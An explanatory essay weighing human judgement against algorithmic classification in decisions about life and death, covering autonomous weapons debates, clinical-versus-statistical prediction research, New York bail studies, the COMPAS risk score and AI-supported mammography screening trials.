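# Human judgement and machine classification in life-and-death decisions

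## What do the claim and the counterclaim say?

Many laws, military policies and professional codes require a human to make or approve decisions that can kill or save someone, such as whether to fire on a person or operate on a tumour. Software now does part of the work behind such decisions. Much of this software consists of learned systems, which learn how to sort cases from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Critics of the human requirement argue that these systems sort cases more accurately than people do, so requiring a human leads to avoidable deaths. Defenders reply that the decision involves more than sorting cases.

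The dispute depends on what "classification" and "judgement" mean. Classification means assigning a case to one of several categories, such as "malignant" or "benign". Judgement means deciding what to do in a case, including how to weigh what is at stake and whether the usual categories fit.

### One decision from both sides

In 2004 a team of US Army Rangers was hiding in the mountains of Afghanistan when a girl of five or six came towards them with some goats. She circled the team, glancing at them, and they realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position to the Taliban. Paul Scharre, who was on the team, opens his later book about autonomous weapons with this episode. He says the law of war allowed them to shoot her. Burt (2018) explains that anyone who takes part in hostilities is a lawful target at any age. Scharre told Stanford News (2019) that shooting her was never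 an option, and the team moved away. He told Freethink that a robot that complied perfectly with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

People who want a human in charge emphasize that the Rangers correctly classified the girl as a scout. She lived because they chose not to act on that classification, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped her.

The other side considers the case unusual. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Compassion cannot prevent such a mistake, because the soldier believes the target is a fighter. The two estimates differ considerably, and neither measures how a machine would have performed in the same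 places.

Heller also points out that mercy can put soldiers at risk. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers frightened off an unwary German instead of shooting him, and their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the trenches were. The girl's radio posed the same risk. An engineer could also program a weapon never to fire on small children. That rule would have saved this girl, but it leaves open who would notice the next case that no rule covers.

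### The arguments in steps

The claim runs as follows:

1. Some decisions about life and death need judgement.
2. Humans have judgement reliably, and machines do not.
3. Whoever lacks the judgement that a decision needs should not make it.
4. Therefore a human must make or approve these decisions.

The counterclaim starts elsewhere:

1. Life-and-death decisions turn on classification: combatant or civilian, malignant or benign.
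2. Learned systems classify such cases more accurately than the people who would otherwise decide.
3. More accurate classification means fewer wrongful deaths.
4. A required human will spoil or delay more correct machine decisions than the human will rescue wrong ones.
5. Therefore requiring a human adds deaths.

The opening premises conflict less than they seem to, because one attack can require both classification and judgement. Scharre distinguishes the two in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*. Whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake has a factually correct answer, which a machine might find, but how many civilian deaths would be "proportionate" to a military gain is a judgement call. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further and treats such context-specific assessments as value judgements that humans must make. A defender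 of the counterclaim therefore has to show either that the judgement call is really a classification or that it seldom determines who dies.

Heller mainly disputes the second premise of the claim. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls their anger, whereas decades of psychological research describe people as biased, tired and frightened, especially in combat. His criticism of the comparison is fair, but it does not establish the second premise of the counterclaim, because his conclusion is a forecast that it is "only a matter of time" before the weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. Whether a system is already more accurate has to be measured for each task.

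A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog grants that human decisions are biased and inconsistent, but adds that there are limits to how bad a sensible person's wrong decision will be, while a machine can go wrong far more dramatically. If so, a system could make fewer mistakes on average and still do more harm, and the third step of the counterclaim would fail. The fourth step might also fail, because a human and a machine together might do better than either alone. The requirement would then save lives even if the machine alone outperformed the human alone.

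### Three meanings of "a human is needed"

People who agree that a human is needed may have quite different reasons, and better classifiers threaten only some of them.

**Humans make fewer errors.** *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics who argue that autonomous weapons, because of their technical nature, cannot satisfy the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from lawful targets. This argument is about accuracy, so it holds only if human judgement makes errors fewer or less harmful. It assumes that humans decide such cases better than machines, and a classifier that matched human judgement in real use would refute it.

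**Humans grasp moral features that machines miss.** *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that flexible moral reasoning requires emotions. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, says that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, so a computer's knowledge of the same fact would be superficial.

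Better classifiers could refute part of this. Where people agree on a feature and can label it, such as a raised white flag, a system can learn to detect it, and testers can compare its accuracy with that of soldiers. That comparison requires a ground truth (a record of correct answers), which doesn't exist for features that nobody thought to label or cases where thoughtful people disagree. Heller doubts that the human advantage is large anyway, and cites figures from Vietnam according to which about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. Those figures suggest that restraint towards enemy fighters is uncommon, but they are weak evidence of how soldiers treat a child with a radio.

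**Only a human has the standing to decide.** Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a passage quoted by Heller that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of using force "even if it may be more accurate than humans". In *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), Scharre similarly asks which decisions need humans because machines should not make them, even if they could. Reasons of dignity and responsibility support this claim. Low error rates cannot refute these reasons, because their defenders already accept that machines may be more accurate.

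Heller replies that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules and does not decide anything, and that the humans who set those rules have already decided to kill. Heyns wanted a person to decide afresh in each instance, so the two men disagree as much about when a human has to decide as about whether one has to.

Another post on the ICRC's blog helps distinguish these positions by contrasting two readings of the law of war (ICRC, 2018). Some readers ask whether fewer civilians died, and they would accept a machine with a better record. Others think the law demands the best decision "humanly" possible, and they would still want a commander to weigh the military gain against the civilian harm, even if people later criticised the result.

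Public opinion seems to depend more on the moral features than on the number of errors. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* reports research by Bigman and Gray, who found that people were averse to machines making life-and-death choices in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion depended on a view of machine minds as incomplete, lacking the capacity to reason or to feel. These findings describe people's attitudes and don't show whether humans or machines decide better.

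### Counting errors

"More accurate" can mean several things. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a scan and 50 of them have a malignant tumour. The base rate, the share of cases that truly belong to the category sought, is 5%. Two deciders, A and B, read every scan, and either could be a doctor or a machine.

| Result among 1,000 patients | Decider A | Decider B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, called malignant (true positive) | 45 | 40 |
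| Tumour, called benign (false negative) | 5 | 10 |
| No tumour, called malignant (false positive) | 95 | 19 |
| No tumour, called benign (true negative) | 855 | 931 |
| Sensitivity | 45 of 50 = 90% | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| Specificity | 855 of 950 = 90% | 931 of 950 = 98% |
| All correct answers | 90% | 97.1% |

A false positive is a case wrongly put into the category being looked for, and a false negative is a case wrongly left out of it. Sensitivity is the share of real tumours that the person or machine finds. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that the person or machine clears.

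B makes 29 errors and A makes 100, but B misses twice as many cancers. Someone who called every scan benign would be right 95% of the time, more often than A, but would find no cancers. The base rate also affects how many of A's alarms are correct. Of the 140 patients A flags, only 45 have a tumour, about one in three. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had tumours, the same sensitivity and specificity would make nine in ten of A's alarms correct.

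A and B could even be the same system at two settings. A classifier often produces a probability, and a decision threshold sets how high that probability must be before anyone acts. Lowering the threshold finds more tumours and causes more false alarms.

In war, the harms of the two kinds of error are reversed. If the 50 were fighters in a crowd of 1,000, A would mark 95 civilians for attack and B would mark 19, while each fighter missed might go on to kill someone. Neither column shows how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other, and the third step of the counterclaim depends on that ratio.

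### In the loop and on the loop

Rules that require a human also differ in what the human has to do. Some require a human in the loop, who must approve each decision before it takes effect, while others require only a human on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it.

Some weapons can switch between human and automatic control. In a 2018 talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, Scharre described the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Most of the time, people decide what it fires at. When missiles might arrive faster than people can cope with, the crew can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it shoots at anything with the right speed, altitude and radar signature. Scharre counted more than 30 nations that used such human-supervised weapons to defend ships, vehicles and bases. The US Defense Department classes them as autonomous weapons because, once activated,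 they select and attack targets without further human action, even though an operator can intervene.

An operator in the loop who hesitates prevents the shot, even if it would have saved the ship, whereas an operator on the loop who hesitates allows it, even if the target is an airliner. On-the-loop supervision therefore catches a false positive only if someone notices it in time.

Heyns demands a fresh decision each time, which requires a human in the loop. Scharre reads the law of war more loosely, and argues in his essay for the ICRC's blog that one person's approval can cover an attack on many targets. This holds as long as the person knows enough about the circumstances and there are limits on where and when the weapon can operate and what types of target it can attack.

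### Weizenbaum and Moor

Both arguments were in print before machine-learning systems could do much. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and was troubled that users thought it was intelligent. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may even reach "correct" ones, but objects that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

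Weizenbaum treats calculation as a logical process that can have only one outcome. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, he contrasts deciding, which a programmer can automate, with choosing, which comes from judgement and involves emotion and other non-mathematical factors.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by a founder of artificial intelligence research, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence. But he argued that a computer learns from experience of the world that differs from a person's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, because he feared that it would teach patients to see themselves as objects.

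In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who can neither see nor hear come to understand the world much as others do, so a difference in experience need not prevent understanding. The example is weaker than he supposed, since such people share hunger, pain and family life with everyone else. He asked a better question when he asked whether it would be immoral to try to build a program for psychiatric treatment if it were subject to the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects.

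Weizenbaum also makes two different arguments. In a longer extract in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he says that since nobody can now make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Progress could overturn that argument, but not his objection to the bases of a machine's decisions if those are "always and necessarily" unacceptable.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) discussed the passage about judges and psychiatrists. He thought Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. He argued that a physician from outside a community may treat its sick better than any member of it, and that a computer may make good decisions about infections without ever having one. Moor considered a computer's competence at a given task "essentially an empirical matter", and he thought it was still unknown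 for most tasks.

Moor proposed two kinds of evidence. Under clear standards, where each decision is plainly right or wrong, the record of past decisions is enough. For example, nobody asks a bettor who keeps picking winners to explain the choices. Under fuzzy standards, where correctness is hard to establish, the justifications for the decisions matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using more than 200 hand-written rules and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

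Moor then rejected three tempting maxims:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* If a computer made some medical decisions far better, the lives saved would outweigh the wish to decide.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently.* Some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* Suppose computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over. There would then be a strong moral case for removing the override.

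Moor's driving example contains almost the whole counterclaim, including its fourth step, but he assumed the accident figures rather than measuring them. He also argued that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them come first, because people use those goals to judge every other decision. In his view, humans also remain responsible for asking how competent a computer is and why anyone should use it.

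Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can hold values back in this way, because values are intertwined with the computer's decision making. With the scans, for example, moving the threshold from B's setting to A's finds five more cancers but produces 76 more false alarms. This seemingly technical adjustment involves ranking a missed cancer against a healthy patient's needless treatment, and Moor wanted humans to do that ranking.

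## When did formulas first outperform experts?

By 1979, when Moor called a computer's competence an empirical matter, researchers had been comparing formulas with experts for half a century. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the earliest comparison they know of to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He checked 21 facts about each one, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for everyone.

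In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked how best to combine a given set of facts about a person into a prediction. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, he put this question at the centre of applied psychology. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical method, a fixed rule combines them, so anyone who applies the rule to the same facts gets the same answer. The facts can be test scores or an expert's own impressions.

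Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. In one of them, a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient's character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%.

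William Grove later searched for every comparison published in English since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behaviour, and found 136 usable studies. He and Meehl counted a win only when the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The full analysis, which Grove published with four colleagues in 2000, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of counting, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%.

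Formulas therefore tied about as often as they won. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because it usually costs less, but cost matters less when a life is at stake. The results look worse for experts because most of the studies gave them all the formula's information and more, while none gave the formula extra information. Training and experience made little or no difference, and the eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

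### Equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that formulas outperformed experts even when every measure had the same weight instead of a carefully fitted one. To build such a formula, a researcher puts each measure on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), then adds up the results.

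Suppose that applicants to a graduate school average 650 on an entrance test, with a standard deviation of 100, and have an average grade of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A simple formula counts how many standard deviations an applicant is above or below each average and adds the two numbers. An applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade of 3.3 gets 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and ranks higher. Few members of an admissions committee could do this comparison in their heads, because few know how widely each measure varies.

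Dawes compared several ways of making the same predictions. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the random weights, he and a colleague drew 10,000 sets, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
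|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Exact weights matter little because differently weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. If X and Y are unrelated measures, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Weights fitted to a small sample can do worse than equal ones, since they partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

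Even the best of these predictions were poor, since a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in outcomes. The committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from just 23 students. One dean told Dawes that a formula with twice the committee's correlation was no great improvement, since "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest of the variation.

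### Why the formulas won

Experts may judge the same facts differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. Researchers isolated the effect of this inconsistency by building formulas that imitated individual experts. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using patients' personality tests. Researchers fitted a formula to each psychologist's answers, and 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Each formula was based only on that psychologist's judgements, so its advantage came from removing inconsistency.

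Experts also weight facts badly. Dawes describes a 1972 study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. All the patients later died, and the ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. A formula that used the doctors' own observations did predict survival. Dawes concluded that people know what to look for but are poor at combining what they find.

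Experts could correct their weights if they learned how their predictions turned out, but they seldom get clear feedback. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it carelessly and receive the small tip he predicted. An admissions officer sees accepted students do well and takes the credit, although the teaching may have caused their success. Grove and Meehl recommend tallying each clinician's hits and misses, which a clerk could do, but note that clinicians rarely have such a tally.

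### The broken leg

The best-known objection to formulas comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a 0.84 probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast. Anyone would now ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but the many kinds of rare fact might together affect a sizable share of cases.

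Grove and Meehl reply that, for yes-or-no predictions, an expert's score can differ from a formula's only in the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would have the better record overall, and in the 136 studies they did not. Most of those experts had extra information that could have revealed an exception like the broken leg. In the 2000 analysis, experts even did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews. Grove and Meehl explain that a hip cast is plain to see and certain to affect walking, whereas a parole board's hunch that a prisoner has changed is much less reliable evidence.

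An expert with a poor overall record can still make some good overrides (decisions that replace the formula's recommendation). In an invented example, an expert and a formula each judge 1,000 cases and disagree about 200. In 20 of these, the expert has spotted a real "broken leg", a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out, and is right 18 times. The other 180 disagreements come from the expert's inconsistency and bad weighting, and the expert is right only 62 times.

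| Who decides | Correct among the 800 agreed cases | Correct among the 200 disputed cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Formula | 600 | 120 | 720 |
| Formula, except in the 20 broken-leg cases | 600 | 136 | 736 |

Grove and Meehl accept that, although formulas outperform experts, using both might give the best results. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. If research confirmed it, they say, experts should learn to override a formula only on very clear evidence.

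The broken leg example supports keeping a human for the sake of accuracy, because a person can correct a false prediction using a fact the formula lacks. The Rangers' decision in Afghanistan does not fit this example, because they learned nothing that made their identification of the girl wrong.

### Bail in New York

The early formulas used a handful of facts, and researchers often chose the weights by hand. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with a system that learned from data. The study used records of about 758,000 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whom a judge had released or jailed to await trial. The system estimated risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. In most of the analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain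 in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that this is the risk judges there have to predict.

Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the system rated riskiest, and more than half of those they released failed to appear in court. But it is difficult to compare the judges' whole record with the system's, because the data show what defendants did only if a judge released them. Nobody knows what a defendant whom a judge jailed would have done if the system had released them. The judge may also have had a good reason that is missing from the file, such as threats made in the courtroom.

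Outcomes are missing only for defendants whom judges jailed, so if the system would jail someone whom a judge released, the outcome is on record. Kleinberg and colleagues used this fact. They also relied on some judges being more lenient than others, and on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants.

An invented example shows the method. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 850, and 130 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 750, and 105 of them fail to appear. The researchers start with the 850 people the lenient judge released and count the 100 that the system rates riskiest as jailed. If 50 of those 100 failed to appear, 80 failures remain among the other 750. Following the system's ratings would then jail as many people as the strict judge did, with 25 fewer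 failures to appear. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 850.

The best-known results come from a simulation that ranked all defendants afresh. It cut crime by up to 24.7% at the judges' existing jailing rate, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These estimates need a stronger assumption than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. If the judges had often spotted real warning signs that were missing from the records, the estimates are too high.

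Another finding makes that less likely. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' own decisions, and its choices led to less crime than the judges' did. Formulas built to imitate psychologists had also outperformed the psychologists. Whatever the judges noticed outside the file seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

The judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities. In the simulations, the system could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also narrowing the racial disparities. But the simulations assumed that the system's ranking would be followed, and real judges can overrule a risk score.

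### Untrained people against a risk score

In the same year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a result that seemed to point the other way. They compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts had used on more than a million offenders, with 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average, people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Pooling people's answers about each defendant raised their accuracy to 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*.

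Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues responded in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the algorithm was more accurate than individual people but only as accurate as a group of 20. The distinction matters because a defendant normally faces one judge.

Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that Dressel and Farid also found that two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted as well as COMPAS, which uses more than one hundred pieces of information. Dawes would have expected this. The result is a reason to doubt that courts need an elaborate commercial product, but it doesn't count against formulas, because the two facts were also combined by a formula. *Psychological AI* describes a similar approach to predicting failure to appear in court, in which researchers select a few facts, fit weights to them and then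 round the weights to predict better.

The test also gave people unusually favourable conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) point out that the descriptions contained only a few highly relevant facts, that participants learned after every guess whether they were right, and that 48% of the defendants reoffended. Judges have long files, seldom hear what a defendant went on to do, and often have to predict rarer events. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and then varied these conditions, using 645 online participants and four sets of cases.

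Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then asked about arrests for violent crime, which had a base rate of only 11%. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and people who received feedback were right 83% of the time. People without feedback were right only 60% of the time because they kept predicting violence that did not happen, even though the instructions repeatedly told them the base rate.

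Predicting no violence by any defendant would have scored as well as COMPAS, the same problem as with calling every scan benign. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a risk score at least as high as that of a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Ranking people at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

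Detailed descriptions widened the gap between people and formulas in ranking offenders by risk. In one set of cases, 9% of offenders on probation returned to prison. When participants read about ten further risk factors, such as drinking and employment, the half of the offenders they thought riskiest included 58% of those who returned. The half rated highest by an existing risk score included 74%, and the half rated highest by a formula the researchers fitted themselves included 80%. The formula made better use of the extra facts, while people did about as well without them.

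The participants were not judges, so the experiment cannot show how much professional experience would help. But Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which algorithms also predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did.

### From forecasts to decisions about life

Research since 2024 has made the case against the New York judges more precise. Ashesh Rambachan tested whether accurate risk estimates, combined with any consistent view of how bad the two kinds of error are, could explain a judge's decisions. If not, the judge must be misjudging risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported his estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. For those judges, this answers the objection that they only look inaccurate because they value different things. The estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't show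 that the others predict well.

Most of the studies of reoffending measure it by arrests, which depend partly on whom the police suspect. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) describes a system trained on convictions instead, so that a wrongful arrest does not count as a new crime. Its data therefore omit crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction.

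Some of the older evidence concerns life and death directly. The Hodgkin's study tested predictions of survival, and the 136 comparisons included medical diagnoses and prognoses. In those studies, however, a formula usually combined facts that people had already gathered and coded, such as what someone had seen in a biopsy. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a machine can read a scan or recognise a fighter, which learned systems now attempt without a human observer.

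Selectively observed outcomes are a worse problem in war than in bail. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may later learn of the mistake, but a man killed as a suspected fighter can never show by his later conduct that he was harmless. Investigators may establish who he was, but often with less evidence than a court record provides. If a formula were trained on the soldiers' own reports, their mistakes would be counted as correct answers.

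Dawes measured success by correlation, which also suits some decisions better than others. Critics objected that a correlation ignores how much harm each error does. He replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a group, such as the best applicants for a fixed number of places, so a good ranking is enough. That argument would apply to allocating scarce donor organs, once people had agreed what "best" meant, but not to a soldier deciding whether to shoot. No fixed number of people has to be shot, so someone must still set the threshold for shooting.

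Dawes discussed one decision about lethal force. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an armed person more reliably, and opponents said it would cause far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend the bullet it preferred. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead had policymakers decide what mattered and ballistics experts judge how each bullet performed. The policymakers named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, and the experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it.

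Equal weights worked in Denver partly because the chosen bullet was better than the old one in every respect. But Dawes notes that for eight of the bullets, any alternative that was better on one count was worse on another. Choosing among them meant weighing a police officer's safety against injuries to other people, and no record of outcomes could show which weights were correct.

A New York law that took effect in January 2020 let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without posting bail, however risky they seemed, Yale Scientific reported. Dressel welcomed the change, arguing that nobody should lose their liberty because of a risk estimate before a fair trial.

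## Do learned systems diagnose better than doctors?

Newer learned systems can read an X-ray directly or question a patient in ordinary language, which the early formulas could not do. Researchers can therefore now compare machines with doctors at gathering facts as well as combining them. The largest comparisons come from breast screening, in which radiologists check breast X-rays (mammograms) of women without symptoms for cancer.

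### Mammograms read with AI

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, because either of them might miss a cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed a second radiologist. In 2021 and 2022 the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

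To find out what each method had missed, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The count appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

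| MASAI result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The extra detections came without a higher false-positive rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the trial's three analyses, reports a rate of 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 women.

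Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as misses. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women. Sensitivity rose mainly because they found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would not have been diagnosed during the follow-up without AI support. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others slow cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

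The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. That still met the trial's goal, which was to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. There were 38 large interval cancers in the AI group and 48 in the other group, which is encouraging, but these numbers are small.

PRAIM, a German study, covered more women but provides weaker evidence, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women, read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled examinations "normal" if they were very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated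 highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. With AI, they also asked slightly fewer women to return for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. These figures are adjusted, and the unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment widens the gap because radiologists used the AI more often for examinations that the software had labelled normal, which rarely contain cancer.

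More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Invasive cancers rose by about 8%, which could be due to chance. Staff of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper.

### Mammograms read by AI alone

Radiologists read every mammogram in both MASAI and PRAIM, so neither study shows what would happen without them. Eisemann and colleagues simulated a partial replacement, in which nobody reads the 56.7% of examinations that the software labels normal. In the simulation, detection was 16.7% higher and recalls were 15% lower than with standard double reading.

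The simulated programme would miss some cancers that radiologists catch. Of the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the AI group, 20 led to a cancer diagnosis because a radiologist disagreed with the label. The software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first cleared the examination. Radiologists would still read the other 43.3% of mammograms, which include nearly all the cancers they find.

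A 2026 British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system reading 115,973 old mammograms by itself. The mammograms came from five National Health Service screening services, and the study checked which women developed cancer over 39 months. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Its specificity was lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, so it would wrongly flag about nine more of every 1,000 women without cancer.

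Both sensitivities are far below those in MASAI, partly because more late-appearing cancers count as misses when follow-up is longer. Some of those tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram. This affects the software and the radiologist equally, so the comparison between them is still valid.

The long follow-up also reduces a problem like that of the missing outcomes in the bail data. When only the software flags an old mammogram, nobody recalled the woman at the time, so no biopsy shows whether the software was right. If she develops cancer within 39 months, the flag looks justified. If she doesn't, it counts as a false positive, although she may have a slow-growing tumour that nobody has found.

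The main comparison was with one radiologist, but the screening services use two and have a way to settle disagreements. The researchers therefore simulated using the system as the second reader. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. When they ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its decision threshold because the new cases differed from the old ones.

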